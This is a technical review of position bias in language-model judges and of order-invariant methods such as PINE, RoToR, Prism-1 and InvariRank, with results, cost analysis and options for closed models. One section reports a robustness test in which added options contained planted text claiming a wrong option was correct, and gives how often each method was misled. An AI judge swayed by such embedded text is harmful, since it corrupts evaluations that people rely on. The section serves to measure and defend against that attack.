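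Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute the decline on LLMBar to length bias, which position bias had partly masked. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 0.799 there, so a preference for longer answers lowers accuracy. But length may not fully explain the decline. On a subset of LLMBar where length favoured neither answer, the judges still scored only 0.482 after averaging.

Order-averaging can improve a judge's accuracy even when answer length is strongly linked to quality. On RewardBench 2, a classifier given only the answers' lengths predicted the human label 96% of the time, yet averaging improved the judges' accuracy. Averaging lowers accuracy when a judge's preference points to the wrong answer often enough to outweigh what it gets right.

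Wang and colleagues' results show a similar decline with PINE, because Chat-Hard includes LLMBar. These are the average scores, in per cent, over its four adversarial datasets:

| Judge | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 37.1 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 53.7 | 52.7 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 50.2 | 62.0 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 48.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 37.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 42.3 | 39.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 42.8 | 38.9 |
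| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 62.0 | 58.4 |

Eight of the nine judges did worse with PINE. The datasets are small, so a difference of a point or two for one judge means little, but the direction is consistent. Five of the eight started below 50%, and a plausible cause of their decline is that PINE exposed another bias. That explanation is less convincing for the three that started above 50%, since removing position bias alone should have helped them. Weaker instruction-following under PINE may have contributed to their decline.

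With PINE, Qwen1.5-1.8B improved on LLMBar but got much worse on ordinary chat. Its choices became perfectly consistent, but on AlpacaEval's easier pairs it chose the better answer only 17.0% of the time, down from 47.5% without PINE. We would expect this if the judge preferred answers that look worse on the surface, which helps on adversarial questions and hurts on normal ones.

A consistently wrong judge may still contain useful information. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier to predict the human labels from the judges' internal activations, without changing the judges. The classifier scored 0.846 on adversarial LLMBar, and 0.686 after they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. Unlike PINE and swap-and-average, this approach needs labelled examples from the same kind of task.

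### Newer judges

Wang and colleagues tested PINE only on models from 2024 or earlier. There appears to be no published replication on judges released in 2025 or 2026, or on RewardBench 2. Results on RewardBench 2 would not be directly comparable, because its standard task has four answers instead of two, as the judging prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) shows.

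Newer judges can still have a strong position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates this bias for three judges comparing summaries, where zero means no bias and a negative number means a preference for the second summary. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5's replies depended on order in 908 pairs, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts depended on order in only 142 pairs, so invariance would change few of them.

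Averaging over orders can also improve accuracy. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two commercial models pick the most factual answer to each of 300 RewardBench 2 questions, then combined the results from seven answer orders. Accuracy rose from 86.0% to 91.3% with GPT-5.4 and from 86.3% to 89.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gain with Claude, where 17 questions improved and 7 got worse, was not statistically significant.

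These figures overstate the benefit of using seven orders, because Huang and colleagues averaged three rounds of seven and compared them with a single run. In a separate check with one round, changing the order still helped, while repeating the same order did not reliably help. This suggests that order caused some of the errors, but it does not show that PINE would correct them, because averaging leaves the model's attention unchanged.

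## Judging more than two answers at once

When a judge ranks several answers or picks the best one, the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of answers. Two answers have two orders, four have 24, and *k* answers have *k*! (*k* factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*). Ten answers have 3,628,800 orders, far too many to run the judge on every one.

An option that takes less compute is to combine the results from the *k* rotations of the list. For X, Y and Z, the rotations are XYZ, YZX and ZXY. But if the answers arrive as XZY, the rotations are the other three orders, so the combined verdict can still differ.

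Answering correctly in every order also gets harder as the list grows. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) fine-tuned the small model Gemma 2B on multiple-choice questions and tested it on all orders of the options. On PIQA, which has two options per question, it averaged 84.1% accuracy and answered 76.8% of questions correctly in both orders. On ARC-Challenge, which has four-option science questions, it averaged 55.2% but answered only 23.7% correctly in all 24 orders. ARC-Challenge is also harder, so the number of options is only part of the reason for the lower scores.

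An order-invariant judge needs only one run to cover all *k*! orders of *k* answers. But judging more than two answers raises the question of whether adding one answer may change the judge's choice among the others.

### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed a condition that rules this out. His choice axiom requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing X and Y to be the same in every set that contains both. Suppose a judge picks X with probability 0.60 and Y with probability 0.40, a ratio of 1.5. Then someone adds a third answer, Z, which the judge picks with probability 0.20:

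| Answers in the prompt | X | Y | Z | Ratio of X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | 1.5 |
| X, Y and Z, axiom holds | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| X, Y and Z, axiom fails | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

In the last row, adding Z makes the judge switch from X to Y, although Z does not win. The judge could give these same probabilities for every order of the answers, so order invariance does not imply the choice axiom.

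This can happen even with an isolating mask, which keeps the vectors of X and Y unchanged when Z is added. If Z is no longer than the longest of the other answers, the verdict token also keeps its position, and the ratio between its attention to X and its attention to Y stays the same in the first layer. But that layer's output at the verdict token now includes information from Z, so the token has a different query in the second layer and may shift its attention from X to Y. Under PINE or RoToR, X and Y also attend to Z, so their vectors change too.

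Luce proved that a rule that gives every option some chance satisfies the axiom only if each option has a fixed positive value *v* and

$$P(a\mid S)=\frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b\in S}v(b)}$$

where *S* is the set of options. In the example, the values 3, 2 and 1.25 for X, Y and Z produce the first two rows. To find the values, one can compare every option with the same reference option and take the ratio of the two probabilities. The axiom guarantees that these ratios also hold in larger sets.

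The axiom is less appealing when two answers are nearly identical. Adding a copy of X with the same value of 3 lowers the judge's confidence in X from 0.60 to 0.375, though X still beats Y, which has a probability of 0.25. The two copies together now have a probability of 0.75. Teng and colleagues suggest merging duplicates first.

### Scoring each answer in its own block

Prism-1, which Teng and colleagues introduced in October 2026, builds the axiom into the model's computation. The prompt begins with a shared context that contains the question and asks whether the following candidate is the correct answer. Each option follows as a separate block. As with an isolating mask, the blocks start at the same position ID and cannot attend to one another. But in Prism-1 no text follows the blocks, so no token attends to more than one option.

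The model scores each option at the last token of its block:

$$s(o)=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no})$$

A softmax over these scores gives the choice probabilities. If "yes" is three times as likely as "no" for X and twice as likely for Y, their values are 3 and 2, as in the example. A new option gets its own score without changing the others.

Prism-1 needs fine-tuning, unlike the inference-time methods. No block contains a request for a reply, so without training Prism-1 answered only 28.5% of validation questions correctly with Gemma 4 12B and 32.5% with Qwen3-8B. Teng and colleagues used the same training questions and the same five test sets as in their sorting experiment.

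The results are mostly about tasks other than judging, because most of the test questions are decisions such as routing a customer's message, choosing a tool or selecting an element on a web page. Preferences between responses appear in only one set, in which no domain supplies more than 100 of the 2,521 test questions.

The table gives average percentages over the five sets, with Gemma first and Qwen second. "Ordinary prompting" lists the options under letters. All the methods except Set-Based Prompting, which is untrained, use models trained on the same data. For the last column, Teng and colleagues added each of ten irrelevant options in turn and counted the questions on which at least one made the model switch between the original options.

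| Method | Accuracy | Changed by one shuffle | Moved by an added option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 80.4 / 77.9 | 7.1 / 7.4 | 11.7 / 11.6 |
| Average over rotations | 81.0 / 77.9 | 2.3 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 4.8 |
| Options sorted A–Z | 81.1 / 78.7 | 0 / 0 | 7.6 / 6.2 |
| Set-LLM | 75.5 / 72.1 | 0 / 0 | 11.2 / 15.7 |
| Set-Based Prompting | 48.1 / 50.9 | 0 / 0 | 34.1 / 28.6 |
| Prism-1 | 79.5 / 78.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

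Prism-1 was about as accurate as ordinary prompting, with no statistically significant differences. When one irrelevant option, chosen at random, was added, ordinary prompting switched between the original options on about 3% of questions.

Teng and colleagues also measure how often a model answers a question correctly both before and after a shuffle. Prism-1 leads ordinary prompting on this measure by 1.6 points with Gemma and 3.7 with Qwen. Like consistent accuracy in pairwise judging, the measure favours an invariant method even if the method's decisions are no better on average.

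Prism-1 trailed ordinary prompting by about 4 points with both models on JevBench, the only set with no training questions. Judges are often given kinds of questions they weren't trained on, so this gap matters more for judging than the tie on average.

The low scores for Set-Based Prompting add to the evidence that it can fail badly on instruction-tuned models. It scored 25.3% and 29.0% on a set with 20 options per question, but 78.4% and 61.2% on JevBench, which has three to six. The sets differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the earlier document tests, where accuracy fell as the number of segments grew.

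### Answers that recommend another answer

An added option can also contain text meant to influence the decision. Teng and colleagues added options with text such as a note that a particular wrong option was the correct answer. For the most effective wording and position, these are the percentages of choices that moved to the named option:

| Method | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 23.1 | 9.6 |
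| Options sorted A–Z | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Set-LLM | 22.7 | 15.3 |
| Set-Based Prompting | 54.8 | 31.4 |
| Prism-1 | 0 | 0 |

The two order-invariant set methods were among the easiest to mislead, so order invariance gives no protection against this kind of attack. A judge could be misled in the same way if one answer contained a note praising another. Scoring each answer separately prevents that, but an answer can still contain text intended to raise its own score. Misleading text in the shared context can also affect every score.

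### Isolated against two-way attention

Two sets of results seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues found that PINE's two-way attention between answers worked much better on RewardBench than isolating the answers. Teng and colleagues found that an untrained "bidirectional" prompt got only 23% of validation questions right with Gemma and 20% with Qwen, while isolated blocks got 68% right with both models.

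However, the bidirectional prompt was not a version of PINE. It uses the design of Set-LLM, which lets tokens attend to later tokens throughout the prompt, including within an option, but blocks direct attention between different options. Options can still influence one another indirectly, because the question attends to all of them and they attend to the question. The designs differ in several ways:

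| Design | Direct attention between answers | Attention within an answer | Position IDs | Where the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINE | Yes | Causal | Re-assigned, no overlap | In generated text after the answers |
| Set-LLM, and the untrained bidirectional prompt | No | Two-way | Shared | In the answer text after the options |
| Set-Based Prompting | No | Causal | Shared | After the options |
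| Isolated blocks in the 68% test | No | Causal | Shared | At the end of each block |

The 68% result also depended on what followed the option in each block. Teng and colleagues repeated the question there and added the start of a reply, to show the untrained model what to produce. Without this text, isolated blocks scored the 28.5% and 32.5% given earlier.

The tasks also differed. Wang and colleagues used pairs of full answers, while half of Teng and colleagues' 200 validation questions came from sets with 20 short options each, such as customer intents or discussion topics. A model can often tell whether a message is about a lost card without reading the other 19 intents.

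The 23% and 20% figures suggest that a model trained with a causal mask fails when tokens within a text can attend to later ones. PINE avoids this by keeping attention causal inside each answer, so the figures are not evidence against it.

Training narrowed the gap but did not close it. Teng and colleagues started from Prism-1 and trained a variant in which, by their description, the options attend to each other. Accuracy fell from 79.6% to 74.4% with Gemma and from 77.7% to 74.8% with Qwen. This variant is closer to Set-LLM's design, so the drop may come from two-way attention within the text rather than from the options attending to each other.

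Another of their experiments came closer to PINE by adding direct attention between options while keeping each block causal. In every layer, each block could also attend to the last token of every other block, through a gate that training could open or close. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points with both models, and training left the gates at only 4% of full strength on average. When the researchers forced the gates open, Gemma's accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Direct attention therefore didn't improve accuracy on these tasks, though it didn't reduce it by much.

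### Why shared positions need isolation

Egressy and Stühmer did test direct two-way attention between options, with a fine-tuned Gemma 2B. These are the accuracies in per cent with and without it:

| Questions | Options attend to each other | Options isolated |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 81.2 | 84.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.3 | 57.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| SIQA | 71.2 | 75.4 |

Isolation was better on all four sets, by 2.6 to 6.5 points. But both versions gave the options shared position IDs, which can make two-way attention fail. Suppose a question asks about the numbers 5 and 7, and each word or number below is one token:

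| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | Sum is 12 | Product is 35 |
| Both wrong | Sum is 35 | Product is 12 |

In both rows, "Sum" and "Product" have the first position, "is" has the second, and the two numbers have the third, so the rows contain the same tokens at the same positions. If every token can attend to every other, the model has no information about which number belongs to which word, and its output must be the same for both rows.

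An isolating mask solves this by letting "Sum" attend only to the number in its own answer. PINE solves it by giving the two answers different positions. Egressy and Stühmer's comparison therefore supports isolation when answers share positions, but it does not show that isolation works better than PINE.

Of these comparisons, only Wang and colleagues' experiment tested pairwise judging, and two-way attention worked better there for a judge without extra training. With their isolating methods, the model still had to decide after both answers, from text with unfamiliar masks and repeated positions. A Prism-1 block instead computes exactly the same thing as an ordinary run on the context and one option. This difference could explain why isolation worked well in one paper and badly in the other, but nobody appears to have tested PINE and separately scored blocks on the same judging task.

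### Re-ranking lists of recommendations

Recommendation systems have a similar problem, because they often use a language model to sort a list of candidates that another system has selected. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, April 2026) presents InvariRank, a model fine-tuned for this task. InvariRank uses an isolating mask and shared position IDs, and scores each candidate by the average log-probability of its tokens given the user's history.

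Although the candidates cannot attend to one another, they still compete during training. For each pair in which candidate *i* is more relevant than *j*, the loss is

$$\ell_{ij}=|\Delta \mathrm{nDCG}_{ij}|\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-\sigma(s_i-s_j)}\big)$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores, σ is a constant, and nDCG measures ranking quality from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top of the list. The first factor is how much nDCG would change if the two candidates swapped places, so mistakes near the top count more. With σ = 1, the second factor is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the better candidate scores 2 higher.

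Bito and colleagues tested two models on lists of 25 films or books. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned with the same loss, but with ordinary attention and positions. They measured ranking quality over the top ten places and used Kendall's τ to measure consistency between different input orders.

| Data and model | Quality, ordinary | Quality, InvariRank | τ, ordinary | τ, InvariRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
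| Films, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.886 | 0.988 |
| Films, Mistral 7B | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.877 | 0.994 |
| Books, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.411 | 0.387 | 0.776 | 0.983 |
| Books, Mistral 7B | 0.462 | 0.417 | 0.741 | 0.985 |

InvariRank was much more consistent but lost between 2% and 10% of the baseline's ranking quality. τ should be 1 in exact arithmetic, so rounding probably reordered some candidates with nearly equal scores.

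In an ablation with Llama on the films, nearly all of the loss came with the isolating mask. Over the top five places, the ordinary fine-tuned model scored 0.768, compared with 0.730 with the mask alone and 0.726 with both the mask and shared positions. Shared positions alone gave 0.247, which fits Egressy and Stühmer's explanation of why shared positions fail without isolation.

Bito and colleagues acknowledge that isolating candidates may discard useful comparisons between them. Their method lost quality, while Prism-1 roughly matched ordinary prompting. One possible reason is that ranking 25 plausible films depends more on fine distinctions than choosing the one correct intent or tool does. The two systems also differ in their scores and training, which could also explain the contrast.

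### When a judge has to compare answers directly

Separate scoring works well when the judge checks each answer against a fixed standard, such as a known result, a set of tests or a detailed list of criteria. It also works well when answers are added over time, because the judge has to score only the new ones and the existing scores remain valid.

Separate scores also always produce a consistent ranking. A pairwise judge can rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, even if each verdict is order-invariant. Such a cycle is impossible if each answer has one score.

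A judge needs to compare answers directly when the criterion concerns the other answers. For example, it can't pick the most original of five stories by looking at each one alone if originality means being unlike the other four. The choice axiom is the wrong requirement here, because adding a sixth story that resembles the favourite should change the verdict. Teng and colleagues give "none of the above" and "the odd one out" as similar cases.

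Comparison can also help when the standard is fixed but the judge has trouble applying it. The results on RewardBench's reasoning problems suggest this, since judging each answer alone does much worse there. A judge that could find every mistake on its own would have less need to see the other answer.

One compromise is to score all the answers separately and then compare the best two with PINE. PINE would then handle only two segments, which avoids its difficulties with long lists of documents. The result would be order-invariant, but it would not satisfy the choice axiom. Suppose X has the highest score and Y the second highest, but Y wins the direct comparison. If we add Z, which scores higher than Y but loses to X in a direct comparison, the final comparison is between X and Z. X now wins instead of Y, although Z has nothing to do with which of them is better.

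Teng and colleagues tried a related two-stage design, in which a small trained layer compared the five highest-scoring options. Accuracy rose by 0.1 points with Gemma and 0.4 with Qwen, both within the variation between runs. Most of their tasks didn't require comparing options, so a fairer test would use long answers to reasoning problems, with four or more answers per question as in RewardBench 2.

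## Running cost and use with closed models

In tests by Wang and colleagues, a judge running PINE took about twice as long as the same judge without it. Running the unmodified judge on both orders and averaging the results (swap-and-average) also takes about twice the computation of a single run, and it needs no access to the model's internals. For two answers, PINE should therefore be compared with swap-and-average rather than with a single ordinary run.

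### Runs per verdict

This table compares the methods for a judge that reads two answers:

| Method | Runs per verdict | Extra work on each generated token | What the software must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting before prompting | 1 | None | Nothing new |
| Head ablation | 1 | None | Edited weights |
| Isolating mask | 1 | None | A custom mask and custom position IDs |
| RoToR | 1 | None | A custom mask, and position IDs that depend on which answer attends |
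| PINE | 1 | Ranking the answers in every head and layer | The same as RoToR, plus position IDs that differ between heads |
| Attention calibration | 1, plus up to 2 that only read the prompt | Rescaling the attention on each answer | Reading and changing attention weights |
| Swap-and-average | 2 | None, but the judge writes two replies | Nothing new |

Attention calibration needs one extra run per slot to measure how much attention Hsieh and colleagues' dummy answer receives there. A developer could take these measurements once and reuse them for every pair of answers, but only if a slot attracts the same attention in every prompt.

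Head ablation takes many runs to set up, about 205,000 in the earlier example, but adds no computation when the model is used. Setting a head's output matrix to zero has the same effect as setting its output to zero, so a developer can save an edited copy of the model and run it on ordinary software.

### Measured times and memory

PINE took about eight times as long as normal inference on questions with 20 documents, a much larger slowdown than on judging. Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code, which still contained a loop, so a better implementation should be faster.

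PINE reportedly needs little extra memory. A 70-billion-parameter model needed three 80-gigabyte GPUs for the document questions, with or without PINE. The number of GPUs is a coarse measure of memory use, however. The model's weights take about 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, which leaves about 100 gigabytes free on three GPUs, and PINE could use much of that without needing a fourth.

The two-way mask probably explains little of the slowdown. In a prompt with a prefix of 200 tokens, two answers of 500 each and a suffix of 50, the causal mask allows 781,875 pairs of tokens, counting each token's attention to itself. Letting the first answer attend to the second adds 250,000 pairs, or 32%. But this affects only the attention step, and at this length the projections and feed-forward networks account for most of the arithmetic.

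Ranking the answers takes more computation, but two research groups disagree about how much. For *n* tokens and *k* segments, Wang and colleagues estimate PINE's extra computation at order *nk* log *k*, which covers the sorting. Yoon and colleagues add a term of order *n*²*d*, where *d* is the size of the vectors, because PINE has to compute query-key scores without RoPE before it can sort. Their estimate fits the procedure better. With two answers, however, only the suffix and the generated tokens need a ranking, so code written for pairwise judging could skip these scores for the answers.

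Yoon and colleagues timed RoToR against PINE with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. RoToR took 10.4% less time than PINE on four-option MMLU questions, 23.1% less with 10 documents and 43.4% less with 30. Going from 10 documents to 30 multiplied PINE's time by 2.2 and RoToR's by 1.7. They did not time either method on judging. If RoToR also saved 10% on judging, it would take about 1.8 times as long as the unmodified judge, but this is a rough guess because it combines measurements from different code and models.

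For isolated segments, the best timings come from Teng and colleagues. They ran Gemma 4 12B on an H100 GPU to sort bank customers' messages into 20 categories, with no written reply:

| Method | Tokens processed | Attention pairs (thousands) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 282 | 40 | 60 |
| Set-LLM | 322 | 60 | 68 |
| Prism-1 | 221 | 21 | 58 |

Prism-1's mask and shorter prompt removed almost half the attention pairs but saved only 2 milliseconds. When Teng and colleagues repeated the question after every option, as the untrained version of their method requires, the prompt grew to 591 tokens and the time rose to 76 milliseconds. For short texts, the number of tokens seems to affect running time more than the shape of the mask does.

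### Fused attention kernels

Those timings used a plain attention routine. Serving software usually uses a fused kernel, a GPU routine that computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted average together in small blocks. The kernel never stores the full table of attention weights, which for a prompt of 10,000 tokens would have 100 million entries per head. A kernel with a built-in causal mask can also skip the blocks that the mask rules out.

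Attention calibration has to read the attention weights, which a fused kernel doesn't store. An isolating or two-way mask requires a kernel that accepts custom masks. Without one, the software has to use a slower routine that builds the full attention table. PINE also gives the same key different positions in different heads, while ordinary software gives each token one position for the whole model.

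Processing the answers separately can work around some of these problems. Under an isolating mask, each answer attends only to the prefix and itself, so ordinary causal runs on the prefix plus X and the prefix plus Y produce the right vectors for each answer. The software can then combine the stored results and process the suffix, which attends to everything before it.

An isolating mask also lets the judge reuse its work on an answer. Suppose a judge compares ten answers in all 45 pairs. Running every pair in both orders takes 90 runs, and the judge must process the second answer from scratch each time, even if it reuses its work on the first. With an isolating mask, it processes each of the ten answers only once. PINE and RoToR cannot save work this way, because in those methods an answer's vectors depend on the answer it is compared with.

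The two-way mask can use ordinary kernels too, at least for two answers. When the model computes attention for one answer's tokens, the position IDs match those of an ordinary prompt with that answer second. In each layer, the software could therefore call a causal kernel once for X's tokens, with Y's keys before X's, and once for Y's tokens, with X's keys before Y's.

### Cached keys and long replies

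While a judge writes its reply, the software caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens so it does not recompute them for each new token. In RoPE models, it usually rotates each key according to its token's position before storing it. This caching method works with RoToR and isolating masks because every suffix and generated token uses the same positions for the answers.

PINE cannot rely on a single cached copy of keys rotated to fixed positions. For each new token, it uses the unrotated keys to rank the answers, then rotates the keys to positions that may differ from those used for the previous token. The software must either store unrotated keys and rotate them at every step, or store several copies of the keys. In many models, several heads share one set of keys. If two of those heads rank the answers differently, the software must rotate the shared keys to two different sets of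 positions for the same token.

Extra copies would not take much memory. In a model with 80 layers and eight sets of 128-dimensional keys per layer, one more 16-bit copy of the keys for 1,000 tokens takes about 0.16 gigabytes. However, the judge has to repeat the ranking and rotation for every token it generates, which takes more time when it reasons at length.

Let *R* be the time an unmodified judge needs to read the prompt and *G* the time it needs to write its reply. A method that multiplies these by α and β takes

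$$T=\alpha R+\beta G,\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad T_{\text{swap}}=2R+2G$$

Wang and colleagues' factor of two does not separate α from β, and the difference matters. In this invented example, both modified judges take twice the normal time when the reply is short:

| Judge | Short reply (*R* = 1 s, *G* = 1 s) | Long reasoning (*R* = 1 s, *G* = 9 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2 s | 10 s |
| Swap-and-average | 4 s | 20 s |
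| Slower reading only (α = 3, β = 1) | 4 s | 12 s |
| Slower writing as well (α = 1.5, β = 2.5) | 4 s | 24 s |

RoToR should behave more like the third row, since its generated tokens need no extra computation, and PINE more like the fourth. Measuring input processing and output generation separately on a judge would test this.

### What swap-and-average guarantees

If decoding is deterministic, swap-and-average gives the same combined verdict whichever order the two answers arrive in. The developer runs the same two prompts either way, and any rule that treats the two results alike will combine them into the same verdict.

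Two runs often cost a little less than twice as much as one, because both prompts begin with the same instructions and question, and the software can reuse its work on them. The runs can also happen at the same time, so the wait need not be much longer.

The method also deals with label bias, which PINE and RoToR leave in place. If the developer always labels the first answer A, each answer gets both places and both labels across the two orders. In the earlier example, the judge's log-odds of choosing X were 0.3 in one order and 0.1 in the other. Their average, 0.2, is exactly the part due to X's content. This works only when the effects of place and label add to the effect of content.

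### Settling disagreements

When the two runs disagree, the simplest rule is to call a tie. Soumik (2026), in a different paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, tested this rule on five judges. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties in 32.8% of cases. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, the share fell to 12.5% because the two runs disagreed less often.

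On 200 LLMBar questions, where one answer is always better, the tie rule lowered all five judges' agreement with the correct verdicts, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Soumik advises against swapping on such questions. But much of the decline comes from the scoring, which counts every tie as wrong, while a single run gets about half of the unstable pairs right. In the example of 100 pairs, the tie rule would lower the score from 72.5% to 60% without changing either run's verdicts.

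Averaging the scores from both orders avoids most ties. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) has the judge score both answers from 1 to 10 in each order, and the answer with the higher average wins. Suppose X gets 8 and Y gets 7 when X comes first, and X gets 7 and Y gets 9 when Y comes first. The averages are 7.5 and 8, so Y wins. With three sampled replies per prompt, adding the second order raised the cost of judging 80 pairs with GPT-4 from $3.19 to $6.38. For the same cost, six replies in one order reached 60.9% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for three in each order, a difference of about one question.

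A third option is to send the pairs with the most divided verdicts to human annotators. When Wang, Li and colleagues did this for the most divided 20% of pairs, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 73.8% and the cost rose to $23.10. The gain is probably overstated, because the annotators' majority opinion also appears to have defined the correct verdicts.

### When changing the model is still worthwhile

The case for PINE or RoToR gets stronger as the number of answers grows. Judging 20 answers in every rotation takes 20 runs and still does not guarantee invariance. With 20 documents, PINE takes eight times as long as an ordinary run, which is much less than 20 runs would take, and RoToR should be faster still.

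An internal method also helps when the judge has to produce one written verdict. Swap-and-average produces two explanations, which may support different answers. Declaring a tie or averaging the scores gives a single result but still leaves two explanations, so a developer who wants to show one to users or train a model on it has to choose between them. With PINE or RoToR, the judge produces one verdict and one explanation for it.

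To use PINE, a developer needs the judge's weights and enough comparisons to justify the work of changing the software. For a pairwise judge that returns only a letter or a score, swap-and-average is usually the better starting point. PINE beat swap-and-average on RewardBench by less than one point overall, though by more on reasoning.

### What a closed interface withholds

A developer who uses a closed model sends text to the provider and receives text back, sometimes with probabilities. The provider's software splits the text into tokens, assigns the position IDs, applies the mask and computes attention. The developer can't see or change any of these steps, so they can't use attention calibration, head ablation, isolating masks, PINE or RoToR unless the provider builds them in.

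Closed models may return only coarse probabilities. Teng and colleagues found that the commercial model Jev 1.13 rounds them to two decimals. Rounding can hide small order effects and makes ties more likely when the developer averages two runs.

Four options remain:

- **Swapping** the answers and combining the verdicts costs two runs.
- **Sorting** them by a hash of their text costs one run, but the judge's position bias still affects each verdict.
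- **Scoring each answer in its own prompt** removes answer order altogether. It also takes two runs, each with only one answer to read, and the judge can't compare the answers directly.
- **Using an open-weight judge** makes every internal method available. The developer then has to check that the judge is as accurate as the closed one, and that the method works on it.

Rewording the prompt is possible too, but it guarantees nothing. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tried two versions on 500 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. One warned the judge about position bias. The other asked it to review its first verdict for bias and then decide again. The table shows order consistency in per cent:

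| Judge | Standard prompt | With a warning | After reviewing its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0 | 83.9 | 78.2 |

Each version helped two judges and hurt the third. A separate model trained to detect bias lowered the consistency of all three judges, with Gemma's falling to 60.4%. Differences of a point mean little, because Yin and colleagues give Claude's score after review as 91.8% in one place and 92.6% in another. The review needs extra runs, so it costs at least as much as swapping the answers.

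### The order effect in current models

The standard-prompt column shows that answer order still affects judges in use in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on about 63 of the 500 pairs, and gpt-oss-120b on 100. Some of these changes may be due to random variation rather than answer order.

Soumik, by contrast, called position bias negligible in all five judges he tested, most of them released in 2025 or earlier. He showed each judge two identical answers and subtracted the share of verdicts for the second from the share for the first. The difference was at most 0.04. But the judges could declare a tie, which is easy when the answers are identical. The measure can also be zero if a judge favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. Claude Sonnet 4's 32.8% rate of ties after swapping suggests that order still affected many of its verdicts on real pairs, although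 some of those ties may have been ties in both orders.

Order also affects the two commercial services that Teng and colleagues tested, TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.13 and Inception's Mercury Decide, though few of the questions involved judging. The table shows the percentage of choices that changed:

| | Jev 1.13 | Mercury Decide |
|---|---|---|
| Same question repeated | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Options shuffled once | 4.7 | 7.6 |
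| Options shuffled, set that includes some judging | 6.3 | 12.5 |

The first two rows are averages over five sets of questions. The last row covers the only set that includes preferences between responses, though these make up a small part of it. TypeSafe AI warns in its documentation that the order of the options can affect the answer.

Teng and colleagues verified that both services answer the questions in a request independently. A developer can therefore send both orders in one request, but the service still has to answer twice.
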